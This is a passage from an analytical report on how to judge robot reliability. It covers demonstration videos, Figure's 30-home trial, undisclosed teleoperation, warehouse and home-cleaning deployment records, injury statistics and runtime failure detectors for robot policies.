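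Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports gold in three of five categories and silver in the other two. The company had fine-tuned a model based on π0.6, with less than nine hours of data for most tasks. The robot missed one gold because it couldn't hang up an inside-out shirt, as its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. For the other, it peeled an orange with a metal tool, but the company didn't count this because tools were against the rules.

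The medals suggest better performance than the robot's average success rate of 52%. Its average task progress was 72%, and Physical Intelligence writes that the policies are "often not consistent". A version that started from an ordinary vision-language model never succeeded and averaged 9% progress. The experiment is therefore good evidence that robot pretraining helped, and that a few hours of data can be enough for a robot to succeed at a difficult task about half the time.

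The videos were still informative, because one genuine success is enough to disprove a claim that a task is impossible. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says he had expected using a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, which these robots don't have.

Showing that the robot can open other locks isn't enough, because it may have trained on them. Rivière and Denain noticed that it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those particular locks.

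### Thirty rented homes

In September 2026, Figure published a test that covers more of the checklist than any of these demonstrations. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had a humanoid running a new model, Helix 2.5, tidy toys, fold towels and make beds in them. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园) describes the rules and results in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). The robot had to finish the whole task within a time limit, and an attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Figure trained the model for these three tasks, but not in these homes or with the objects in them, and did not change the model during the test.

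The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%.

| Task | Successes in 140 attempts | Rate per object that would give this result |
|---|---|---|
| Make a bed | 94 (67%) | not applicable |
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 87 (62%) | about 89% per towel |
| Put 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 (40%) | about 94% per toy |

The last column assumes that success with one object is independent of success with the others. Comparisons between companies are difficult partly because an attempt can involve different numbers of objects. Sunday Robotics, a rival, reported success in 778 of 785 attempts at folding clothes, or 99.1%, but each attempt involved only one garment. On the same assumption, a robot with that success rate would fold four garments in a row about 96% of the time, still well above Figure's 62%, although Figure's robot was working in unfamiliar homes.

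Figure's sample of 30 homes is much better than the three in π0.5's trial. If Figure spread its 420 attempts evenly, it made 14 in each home. With the same illustrative correlation of 0.3, they give about as much information as 86 independent attempts, so the success rate across similar homes is probably between 46% and 67%. All 30 homes were rentals in one region, and GeekPark's reporter thought they still looked like well-lit show homes.

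Figure reports that the same design succeeded 56% of the time with pretraining on Index, its dataset of human behaviour, and 9% of the time without it. Figure also reports a "scaling law", in which the model's error in predicting movements fell steadily as the company doubled the pretraining data. But it published success rates only with and without the dataset, so it is unclear how far the success rate would rise with more data.

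Figure's earlier videos of Helix 02 show it successfully tidying a living room and cleaning a kitchen. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), its successor, Helix 2.5, matched in 30 new homes the success rate that Helix 02 had reached at a single site where Figure had collected training data. If the tasks were comparable, Helix 02 was failing nearly half the time at a familiar site.

Figure's founder, Adcock (2026), also posted four hours of footage from the homes. That averages 34 seconds for each of the 420 attempts, which is far too short for a robot to fold four towels, so the footage must leave out many attempts or play faster than normal.

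### A humanoid in an unseen kitchen

Helix 2.5 is a trained policy that moves the whole body. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, tried a different arrangement at Stanford, in which the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra directs a Unitree G1 humanoid through a set of ready-made skills. It works as follows:

1. The robot explores the kitchen and records video, depth images and laser scans, while Astra chooses where it should go.
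2. Astra uses the recordings to build a simulated copy of the room, which helps it remember objects that are out of sight.
3. A person makes a request.
4. Astra calls one skill at a time, such as walking to a place, picking something up or opening a drawer. It sees the outcome of each and can retry or change its plan.

Huh and colleagues filmed two tasks. In one, the robot gathers coffee bags on the kitchen island and throws away cartons of spoiled milk and juice. In the other, a person says they have forgotten their medicine. The robot uses its stored images to choose which drawer to open, hands over the medicine and then throws away a carton.

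These videos show that a general-purpose model can direct a humanoid through a long task without training data from that kitchen, although the robot had already explored and mapped the room. The evidence consists of two filmed tasks in one kitchen, with no success rate or count of attempts. Most of the clips of individual skills play at 1.25 times normal speed, but the clip of the robot taking an object out of a drawer plays at between 4 and 14 times normal speed. An occasional mistake in fetching medicine, such as choosing the wrong bottle, could also be serious.

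The AI company Anthropic tested a related setup in which general-purpose models supervise a VLA. The combined system did worse than the VLA alone, although the best models closed most of the gap. But on tasks the VLA couldn't do by itself, the strongest models improved the results. So an impressive video of a general-purpose model directing a robot doesn't show that the robot would do worse without it.

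### Epoch AI's five stages

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain used public demonstrations, company figures and interviews to judge how close robots were to doing a range of jobs. They defined each job in detail, looked at reliability, speed, cost and transfer, and placed the job in one of five stages.

| Stage | What it means | Household, assembly and warehouse tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Cooking simple meals; assembling IKEA furniture |
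| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Cleaning a kitchen; watering plants; taking out the trash; connecting cables inside a PC; inserting keys and other small objects |
| Validated in lab | Robots have most of the skills and reasonable reliability in controlled places | Folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom; sorting packages |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the job in a limited area or role | None of these |
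| Production deployment | Robots do the job commercially and meet safety and quality standards | Picking varied items in a warehouse |

The stages depend heavily on how Rivière and Denain defined each task. In the best furniture assembly demonstration, a robot held planks in place while a person drove all the screws. Robots had plugged cables into the outside of a computer, but none had tried plugging them in inside the cramped case. No robot had taken a trash bag out of an indoor bin or tied it up. Figure's robot could load large dishes into a dishwasher but not forks or knives.

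The main finding of Rivière and Denain's review is that developers rarely demonstrate that skills transfer to new tasks or settings. Most of the robots had trained on a specific task in a specific setting, and Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume a skill will transfer unless someone has tested it. Laundry and tidying were the exceptions; for example, π0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.

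Later work has made parts of the review out of date. Helix 2.5 gives much broader evidence of transfer for folding towels and making beds, but few customers would accept its success rates. Robots have gone from sorting packages continuously for one hour to doing so for several days. For cooking, Rivière and Denain also required a robot to learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations. GEN-1.5 can now learn from one, but only tasks lasting a few seconds, so the review's assessment of cooking probably still holds. HomeBody's tidying doesn't include washing dishes or wiping surfaces, which the kitchen task requires.

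### Who is controlling the robot

Expert teleoperators far outperformed every policy in RoboDojo's physical trials, so a robot can look much more capable in a teleoperated video than it is when a policy controls it. The video shows what the arms and grippers can do, but almost nothing about what the robot would do on its own.

Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) recounts that when the *Wall Street Journal* tested 1X's home robot NEO in October 2025, an operator with a virtual-reality headset controlled it from another room. 1X had labelled the autonomous scenes in its launch video, and the company's head, Bernt Børnich, said that everything the video presented as AI was fully autonomous. 1X's website says that NEO works autonomously by default and that owners can schedule a human expert for chores it doesn't know.

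On 28 October 2026, Token Runner checked ten videos from six makers to see whether the makers said, in each video or on their page about it, who was controlling the robot.

| Label | Videos | Makers |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 3 | Figure |
| Labelled in part | 1 | AGIBOT |
| Not stated | 5 | Boston Dynamics (3), Unitree, UBTECH |
| Not checked, because the video had no captions | 1 | 1X |

Figure released its previous model under the title *Introducing Helix 02: Full-Body Autonomy*, and in *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* it describes the system as capable of "long horizon autonomy across an entire room". A viewer can't tell from either phrase how many attempts Figure made before the one it released.

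Token Runner also says that none of the makers' videos discloses when a person is steering, but it left one video unchecked, so its count does not fully support that claim. A missing label is not evidence of teleoperation. Unitree, for example, labelled a different post "Fully Autonomous" in September 2026 but put no label on the launch video in the count. The sample is too small to support a percentage for the industry, but it does show that several leading makers leave out whether a person is steering.

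Some companies are more open about human help. Physical Intelligence wrote of its Robot Olympics that "All videos are autonomous", according to a copy of the post on LunarCrush, a site that tracks social media. A customer quoted by Physical Intelligence says a better model means less fatigue for its "remote intervention team". That customer's success rates would be easier to interpret with a count of the team's interventions.

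### Why developers show selected footage

Developers have some good reasons for showing their best attempts. A new ability usually appears before it is reliable, and a video can show what is new about it more clearly than a success rate can. Generalist AI considers GEN-1.5 important for the range of things it can learn, not for its success rates. Physical Intelligence says that the Robot Olympics was not a focused research project and that the company didn't do everything it could to raise the success rate. Teleoperation is also useful because it supplies training data.

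Competition also affects what companies film. GeekPark reports that Tony Zhao, the head of Sunday Robotics, asked why an earlier Figure video showed only plastic tableware. Adcock replied with a video of a robot handling glass. The video showed that the robot could handle glass, but one video can't establish how often it would break a glass in regular use.

Developers that publish their failures can draw criticism. After Figure released its full results for the 30 homes, Zhao pointed out that the robot failed nearly half the time, and wrote that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability. Another roboticist, Nikolai Ensslen, welcomed the openness but took the numbers as proof that learning by imitation doesn't generalise. Zhao's point is fair, but Ensslen's goes too far, because a robot that makes two-thirds of the beds in homes it has never seen has generalised to some extent.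 Figure could have avoided both criticisms by releasing only the successful attempts. It is worth $39 billion and relies on investors, so it had a strong incentive to do that, and it deserves credit for publishing the full results.

### How people interpret success rates

Publishing a success rate helps buyers only if they understand it. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who were not roboticists understood these rates. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who didn't finish or repeatedly failed attention checks. Each participant judged 16 tasks from published robot evaluations, such as moving a bottle of tea to a fridge.

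Before each video, participants saw some combination of four kinds of information: the robot's estimated success rate on the task, its most likely failure, its success rate on a similar task, and a real failure from that similar task. The estimates were real results that the researchers presented as the robot's predictions. Participants rated their confidence and comfort, then watched the robot succeed or fail. The researchers chose each video at random, showing successes in proportion to the real success rate.

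People mostly understood success rates as intended. The higher the rate, the more comfortable they were with the robot doing the task in their home. Descriptions of failures didn't make them more comfortable, but 63% found the predicted failures useful and 71% the real ones. More people found success rates useful, with 79% for the robot's estimate and 84% for the rate on a similar task.

They were worse at predicting what would happen. Only the estimated success rate improved their predictions, and with it they were right 61.9% of the time. The tasks had an average success rate of about 66%, so always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate. This may be partly because Sheidlower and colleagues counted neutral answers as predictions of failure.

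When participants were most confident that the robot would succeed, its estimated success rate averaged only about 76%. The researchers see this as a possible sign that people expect more from a robot than its success rate justifies. A robot that cleared the dinner table once a day with a 76% success rate would fail about 88 times a year.

The researchers also questioned 14 people who had watched a real robot arm repeatedly put soup cans on a shelf. The arm usually succeeded, but sometimes dropped a can or pushed one into the shelf. Participants wanted to know how fast the robot worked and how much space it took up. One asked whether a failure would "damage anything or anyone", and another worried about a can falling on a ceramic floor. The sample is small, and both parts of the study used simple kitchen tasks with a single arm, so the results may not apply to a humanoid or to more dangerous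 jobs.

Sheidlower and colleagues recommend that developers routinely describe both the most common failures and the worst ones.

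## Records of robots at work

Robots in daily use face conditions that no tester chose. The most detailed record of such use in this section comes from a warehouse, where engineers control almost everything except the goods. It covers a robot whose movements engineers programmed. Records from homes are much less detailed, and people still operate many of the robots there.

### Amazon's stowing robot

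Vulcan is Amazon's robot system for putting goods on warehouse shelves and taking them off again. Amazon estimates that it can handle about 75% of the types of item in its warehouses, according to Chain Store Age. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, published results for an Amazon robot that fills shelves. It is very probably Vulcan, because its gripper has the same paddles with built-in conveyor belts, and Amazon quotes one of the researchers, Parness, in its announcement of Vulcan. The robot works as follows:

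1. A worker takes items out of plastic boxes, checks them for damage and holds back any that the robot shouldn't handle, such as liquids. One worker feeds three robots.
2. Cameras photograph a fabric shelf unit with up to 52 bins. Neural networks outline the items in each bin and estimate their depth, although elastic bands partly hide them.
3. Software predicts how much space the robot could make in each bin. It then chooses one of up to 32 waiting items, a bin for it and one of a fixed set of movements.
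4. A second machine pulls the elastic bands aside. The robot slides the item into free space, or first pushes the other items together with a thin metal plank.
5. Force sensors measure the space. If there is too little, the robot keeps hold of the item and sends it back to wait for another attempt.

The networks mainly handle perception. Engineers wrote the movements, so no foundation model controls the robot.

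The system had stowed more than 500,000 items when Hudson and colleagues analysed its latest 100,000 attempts. People checked the outcome of every one.

| Outcome | All attempts | Into free space | After pushing items aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item stored correctly | 85.9% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Item kept and sent back | 9.3% | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Defect | 4.8% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

In 3,767 of the 4,830 defects, something fell on the floor. In another 244, the robot damaged goods. The other 819 included items that hung out of the bin.

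These figures look very different from the reliability of over 99%, possibly 99.9%, that Rivière and Denain report for such warehouse robots based on interviews with roboticists. Part of the gap may come from how success is defined. In Amazon's data, 99.8% of attempts caused no damage, 95.2% caused no defect of any kind, and 85.9% put the item where it belonged. An interviewee who counted only damage could correctly say "over 99%". The interviewees may also have had other machines in mind, such as Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads heavy boxes from containers. Still, Amazon's 100,000 checked attempts, with stated definitions, are much better evidence than a percentage from an interview.

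The robots stored an average of 224 items an hour in March 2025, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. At that pace and with the same mix of outcomes, one robot would drop about ten items an hour and damage something roughly every hour and a half. A household could not tolerate that many drops. A warehouse can tolerate some drops and damage, although Hudson and colleagues write that damage must stay very rare for the system to be commercially viable.

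Some of the defects come from a deliberate trade-off. The elastic bands fail to open fully in 4.8% of attempts, but the robot continues because 60% of those attempts still succeed and stopping would waste most of a cycle. This fault accounts for 19% of the attempts in which something fell, and the researchers plan to change how the robot responds to it. The gripper also crushes some very light boxes because it always squeezes with the same force. The researchers expect that adjusting the grip to the item's weight would fix this.

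The outcome table records what happened to each item, not how often a person had to clear a jam or restart a machine. Rivière and Denain write that Vulcan rarely calls for human help. That is plausible, but a worker has already removed the items most likely to cause trouble.

The figures for total exposure are also hard to compare because they use different units. Digital Commerce 360 cites Amazon's figure of more than 500,000 orders at two sites, in Spokane and Hamburg, whereas Hudson and colleagues count more than 500,000 stows at one site. Leonida (2025) reported in *Amazon's Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment* that the Spokane test grew from six robots to 30. Thirty robots, each stowing 224 items an hour for 20 hours a day, would stow half a million items in under four days, so Amazon could by now have a far larger record than it has published.

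### Factories and laundries

Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts during more than 1,250 hours at a BMW car plant in South Carolina. Even if nobody was injured, the rule of three only puts the injury rate below about one per 400 hours. An injury about every ten weeks would be consistent with that limit for a robot that works 40 hours a week.

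The battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs and claims 99% reliability at human speed, according to Rivière and Denain. They consider this notable because the connectors are attached to flexible cables, which twist and sag. At one connector a minute, a 1% failure rate would mean a failure about every 100 minutes. Whether that matters depends on how many failures the robot or a later inspection catches.

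The reported total for DYNA's laundry robots is larger, at 200,000 towels in three months, or about 2,200 a day, but it does not measure how often the robots succeeded. If they had matched the 99.4% success rate of DYNA's 24-hour napkin run, about 1,200 towels would have been folded badly. At 95%, it would have been 10,000. Laundry staff have to refold the bad ones, so the laundry would know how many there were, and that count would be more informative than the total.

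*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes on-site tests of a VLA in a factory in more detail. The robot had to empty a bin of 30 randomly placed bags by moving them one at a time into a package box, with a minute for each attempt. The most common failures were picking up several bags at once and dropping one outside the box, leaving a bag only partly inside the box, and leaving the bag's contents on top of the product. Sometimes the robot tried to recover and failed again.

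Whether or not an attempt succeeded, the bag was out of the bin before the next attempt began. That is a fair way to measure skill on single bags. On a production line, though, a bag hanging out of the box would stay there until somebody dealt with it, and each time that happened would count as an intervention.

### Cleaning homes with a remote operator

Several companies now send humanoid robots into private homes. One of them, Gatsby, completed a paid cleaning in San Francisco on 14 May 2026 for a flat rate of $150, according to Barrientos in *Gatsby's Robot Housemaid Makes First U.S. House Call*. In *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, the Reuters journalist Frandino describes such services as a bet that humanoids can succeed in cluttered, unpredictable homes where automation previously struggled.

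Tau Robotics opened its San Francisco cleaning service in late July 2026. Its chief executive, Alex Koch, said at the time that current AI cannot fully control a humanoid, according to ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026). A person at a central location operates each robot with help from AI. That person also decides when the robot may do a task on its own, according to Maxam's *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (2026).

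Tau's executives describe the robots' independence differently. Koch told CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that the robot doesn't know how to climb stairs or where to vacuum, and that mostly humans direct this. His co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl told MIT Technology Review that it can already vacuum and mop without human help, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Both statements can be true if an operator chooses the spot and the robot then vacuums it. But a customer who heard only Weinzierl's statement would expect a much more independent machine.

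*Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Min, 2026) reported in September that Tau had cleaned more than 50 apartments and condominiums after about a month. By early November the total was a couple of hundred cleanings. If that means 200 and none of them caused a serious injury, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1.5% on the rate of serious injury per cleaning. Koch wants to reach 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. At that volume, a rate of 1.5% would mean 15 serious injuries a week, so the record is still much too short to show that the service is safe.

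The MIT Technology Review reporter booked without at first identifying as a journalist, which makes the account more useful than an arranged demonstration. On the first visit, the robot struggled with the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was over. Weinzierl said heat had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The second visit went better, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. Two visits are too few to give a failure rate, but they show that a remotely operated robot can fail because of a fault in equipment miles away.

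The sample of homes is also selective, because Tau chooses its customers from a list of applicants and they can keep the robots out of some rooms. In MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026), a reporter excluded the bedroom and bathroom, then put away mail and covered photographs before the robots came. The price reflects the value of the footage, which Tau keeps indefinitely for training unless the customer asks Tau to delete it. Tau therefore already has continuous video of its robots at work, and could use it to count spills, collisions and operator takeovers.

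Other home robots also rely on remote operators. Fortune (2025) reported that 1X's NEO needs them for complicated chores such as cleaning a bathroom. Weave's Isaac 0 is a stationary robot that folds laundry, and a remote operator steps in to neaten the last stage of the fold. According to New Atlas, Weave says its robots have folded thousands of pounds of clothing. To judge the robot's own reliability from that figure, a buyer would need to know how many garments it represents and how many an operator finished.

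### Injuries, damage and allegations

The harm documented in these accounts is minor. Robots damaged goods in Amazon's warehouse and knocked over objects in one home. None of the accounts describes an injury, but they cover few hours, and most come from the companies themselves or from reporters' short visits, so they can't show that injuries are rare.

Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that humanoids could injure people because they are heavy, can fall over, and may thrash about and hit someone while getting up. They could also pinch a person who tries to lift them. Tau's operators watch for people who come too close, and can switch a robot to a safety mode that makes it lie down. This removes the risk of a later fall, but the robot still has to get to the floor without landing on anyone or dropping what it is holding.

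In November 2025, Figure's former head of product safety sued the company in a federal court in California. He alleged that Figure had dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. If his account is accurate, a safety specialist raised these concerns, but the filing does not establish that the robots are dangerous.

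Employers in the United States must report work-related deaths and hospital admissions to the workplace-safety regulator, whether or not a robot was involved. Makers of consumer products must report defects that could create a substantial hazard. Neither rule requires companies to publish how many hours their robots worked, so even a complete list of injuries would not be enough to calculate an injury rate.

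The number of robots in use is a poor guide to how many hours they work. CBS News reports a Barclays estimate that about 15,000 humanoids went into use in 2025, 90% of them in industrial settings. Some of those may work two shifts a day, while others may spend most of the week in a laboratory.

### The record of self-driving cars

Public records on self-driving cars are much better. In 2021 the US road-safety regulator ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how many miles they drove and how many times a safety driver took over. The federal crash reports don't include total mileage, but the driverless taxi company Waymo publishes its own, which had reached 127 million driverless miles by September 2025.

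Researchers can combine the crash reports with the mileage to calculate crash rates and compare them with those of human drivers. Waymo researchers did this in a peer-reviewed 2025 paper covering 56.7 million driverless miles in four cities. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The analysis is the company's own, but other researchers can check much of it against the public crash reports. The distance was enough to compare injuries but well short of the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation for deaths.

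| Part of the record | Self-driving cars | The working robots described above |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Mandatory crash reports | Damage counts from one warehouse; reporters' accounts |
| Exposure | Miles driven | Stows, parts, towels, pounds of clothing or visits |
| Human help | Yearly counts of takeovers in California tests | Descriptions of what operators do |
| Comparison with people | Crash rates per mile | Items stored per hour |

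Amazon's study comes closest to the standard for cars because it has a clear denominator, fixed definitions and human checking. But it compares the robot with people only on speed. A count of how many items human workers drop and damage on the same floor would show whether a defect rate of 4.8% is good or bad.

### Driving and handling objects

A good driving record is weak evidence of how well a robot will handle objects. Robots that mainly move from place to place already deliver food in several cities and inspect remote infrastructure, but Rivière and Denain found that most handling and assembly tasks remain in the laboratory.

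One reason is that a robot clearing a table has to touch things constantly, whereas a car or delivery robot can treat almost any contact as an error and use sensors to measure its distance from obstacles. The right force for a saucepan will break a wine glass, and cameras often can't show how heavy, slippery or fragile something is. In Amazon's data, the defect rate was nearly three times as high when the robot first had to push other items aside. Fuller bins probably explain part of that increase, but the researchers also attribute the lower success rate to the difficulty of working in contact with other objects.

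Robots also face a different kind of variety from self-driving cars. Roads vary, but they have lanes, signs and rules, and developers can map them in advance. A single Amazon warehouse may hold more than a million different products, with new ones arriving all the time, and developers have no advance map of household spaces such as the inside of a fridge.

A car can also often pull over safely, while a robot arm may be holding a full pan when it stops. Finally, miles are a reasonably consistent unit, at least within one city, but tasks are not, because folding a towel and handing someone their medicine would each count as one. A useful record for household robots would need separate rates for different kinds of work, and each rate would be based on fewer hours of operation.

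### Commissioning, moving and updating a robot

Each of these records describes a particular system in a particular place. Ando, a researcher at Panasonic, argues in the perspective article *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* that the policy, the robot's body, the site, the people who work there and the safety equipment should be tested together. A hospital delivery robot may drive well and still fail because the lifts are full or the staff have changed their routine. Another robot may have few collisions because a trained engineer restarts it several times a day, and the next hospital may not have that engineer.

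Ando proposes collecting evidence at each stage of a robot's life. Developers would record the robot's setup time, test it at one site, move it to another, and repeat the tests after every change to the model, its instructions or its map. They would also test it with a failing network, a blocked route or too few staff. Each published study would include a short card listing details including setup time, the number and type of interventions, and the update status. Researchers would mark any item on the card that they had not measured, so that readers would not assume it was fine.

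High task success would not make up for a missing safety test. A simple rule of this kind is

$$\Psi = \Bigl(\prod_{g} \mathbb{I}(s_g \ge \theta_g)\Bigr) \sum_j w_j s_j$$

where $s_g$ is the strength of the evidence on a critical matter such as safety or updates, $\theta_g$ is the minimum required, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the evidence meets that minimum and 0 if it does not. The sum is a weighted average of the scores for everything else. A robot that succeeds in 95% of tasks but has not passed any tests since its last update would score zero.

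The difficulty is in choosing the minimums, which Ando leaves to each field. The article has no field data of its own, but it does suggest how to find out whether such scores are useful. Researchers could score robots at the start of a pilot and then count the interventions $Y$ over $h$ hours of work. A standard model for this is

$$\ln E[Y] = \ln h + \alpha + \beta x$$

where $x$ is the readiness score. The term $\ln h$ makes the comparison one of interventions per hour, so a robot doesn't look worse just because it worked longer. If $\beta$ isn't clearly below zero, robots with higher scores don't need less help, and the scoring system has to change.

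During normal work at Amazon, Hudson and colleagues compared the old rule for matching items to bins with a learned model that predicts which attempts will succeed. As shelf units arrived at one robot, software randomly assigned 695 to the old rule and 227 to the new model. The new model raised the pace from about 308 to 326 items an hour, an improvement unlikely to be due to chance.

The test was too small to show whether the new model damaged more goods. It covered about 1,800 stows with the new model, assuming the usual average of eight items per shelf unit. At the earlier damage rate, about four of those would damage something, so even a doubling could easily go unnoticed. Amazon would need about 115,000 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% rise in damage. Thirty robots could make that many in a day and a half, although people would then have to check the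 results. A cleaning service that has made only 200 visits has no comparable way to find out whether a recent update made its robots more likely to damage things.

Updating one part of a system can also make other parts less accurate. Hudson and colleagues report that their learned model needs new training data whenever engineers change the robot's movements, because its predictions are based on how the robot used to behave.

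Koch expects Tau to phase out its human operators around 2028 or 2029, when the robots can do more by themselves. Any safety record Tau builds up before then will partly reflect the operators' work. To learn how the robots would perform without operators, Tau would have to log every takeover, the reason for it, and what the robot was about to do.

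## Detecting failure while the robot is running

A person can help a robot only after learning that it is in trouble. An operator watching one robot can see this directly, but an operator responsible for many robots needs an automatic failure detector. Most detectors compute a score from their observations that should rise as a task goes wrong, and they raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The robot can then stop, try again or ask for help.

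The detection rate is the share of failed rollouts in which the detector raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts in which it does. Many researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful rollouts without an alarm. A detector that raises an alarm in every rollout, or in none, has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

### Plans that change from one moment to the next

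Policies often plan more movements than they carry out before planning again. If a robot plans 16 movements and executes eight, the last eight of each plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the next. A large difference between these two sets of movements suggests that the policy is switching between approaches, perhaps between passing a glass on the left and passing it on the right.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduced a method called STAC that measures this difference. Two plans can differ by chance, since the policy samples its movements, so STAC draws many plans each time and compares their distributions. It adds up the differences over the rollout:

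$$\eta_j = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D(P_i, Q_{i+1})$$

Here $P_i$ is the distribution of the overlapping movements in the plans made at step $i$, $Q_{i+1}$ is the distribution of the same movements in the plans made one step later, and $D$ measures the distance between the two distributions.

STAC can't detect the failure when a robot steadily puts a plate in the wrong cupboard, because the robot's plans are consistent with each other. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, therefore combines STAC with a vision-language model that monitors the robot's progress, in a system called Sentinel. Agia tested Sentinel on ten successful and ten failed attempts by a mobile robot to push a chair into position.

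| Detector | Failures detected | False alarms | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 seconds |
| GPT-4o watching video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 seconds |
| Sentinel (both) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 seconds |

Sentinel was tested on so few rollouts that the exact 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 69% to 100%, and its false-alarm rate could be as high as 45%.

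STAC did much worse on larger policies. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) measured its balanced accuracy in simulation at 58% for π0, 55% for π0.5 and 51% for Fast-WAM. They drew 32 plans at each step instead of the original work's 256, which may explain part of the drop.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a detector that looks for two warning signs, scattered plans and unfamiliar images. To measure unfamiliarity, FIPER uses a network trained to copy the outputs of a fixed, random network on images from successful rollouts. The trained network copies poorly on images unlike those, so a larger gap between the two outputs indicates a less familiar image. FIPER raises an alarm only when both signs persist, because a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene or recover from a brief hesitation.

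Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape, using small policies that each did one task. At their preferred setting, FIPER detected 91% of failures but also raised an alarm in 35% of successful rollouts. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 16% and detection to 72%.

### Signals inside the policy network

*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that uses a VLA's internal signals just before the network turns them into movements. When a rollout is failing, these signals tend to fall in the same region across tasks. A small classifier can learn this region from whole rollouts labelled as successes or failures. Running the classifier adds less than a millisecond to each computation.

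The researchers tested SAFE on tasks left out of its training. In simulation, it gave a failed rollout a higher score than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best earlier method and 50% for guessing. They also collected 780 physical rollouts, half of them failures, from a version of π0 performing 13 tasks, and SAFE again performed best.

A failed rollout often begins well, so labelling every moment as a failure gives the classifier misleading examples. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, instead train a detector to score the most suspicious moment in a failed rollout higher than the most suspicious moment in a successful one. The detector also learns to keep its score low before the sharpest rise and high afterwards. The method improved balanced accuracy by up to 11.7% over the strongest comparable classifier. *VLA-FAIL* (2026)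 needs no failed rollouts. It combines a measure of unusual internal signals with a check on the consistency of plans the policy has already made.

The progress probe is simpler still. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, use π0.5's internal signals to estimate how much of a task remains, then compare the estimate with the usual pace:

$$s_t = \hat{\zeta}_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

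where $\hat{\zeta}_t$ is the estimated share of the task remaining at time $t$ and $\mu$ is the average length of a successful rollout. If a task usually takes 60 seconds, a quarter of it should remain after 45 seconds. If the internal signals suggest that 70% remains, the score is 0.45. The probe learns only from successful demonstrations.

### A vision-language model watching progress

A vision-language model can monitor a robot without access to the policy. In Sentinel, the model receives a description of the task, a series of camera images, the time elapsed and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is failing. The model needs more than one image to make this judgment. When Agia gave GPT-4o only one image in simulated box-closing trials, the model marked every rollout as a failure, including the successful ones. With video, it detected 77% of failures and had a false-alarm rate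 of 9%.

GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply. Agia argues that a robot that has stalled or drifted off course doesn't need an urgent response. That is reasonable, but 14 seconds is too slow for failures such as knocking a glass off a kitchen counter, because the glass reaches the floor in less than half a second.

Robometer, a smaller model trained on videos of successful and failed robot tasks, took about 0.55 seconds in Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests. The progress probe was roughly 20,000 times faster. Liu and colleagues found that Robometer sometimes gave failed rollouts high progress scores, possibly because success and failure can look similar.

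### Predictions from a world model

A monitor that compares a world model's predictions with the camera images can detect that a cup has slipped out of the gripper, because the cup isn't where the model predicted. The prediction error appears only after the slip, so this method detects failures but does not forecast them. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes several related checks, including a detector for two-armed robots that uses the world model's uncertainty as its score.

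Prediction error may be a weak signal of failure. When Liu and colleagues gave their trained predictor movements from a different rollout of the same task, its average error rose by only 13%. If mismatched movements raise the error so little, a threshold on the error alone would probably miss many failures or raise many false alarms.

Two recent detectors instead pass the prediction to a network trained to recognise failure. In ReAP, one part scores the current camera images. The other predicts that network's representation of the scene after the next few movements, and scores it before the robot moves. Either part can raise an alarm. Balanced accuracy was between 77% and 87% in four simulated settings. On a physical robot, it was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes, with 40 rollouts per task.

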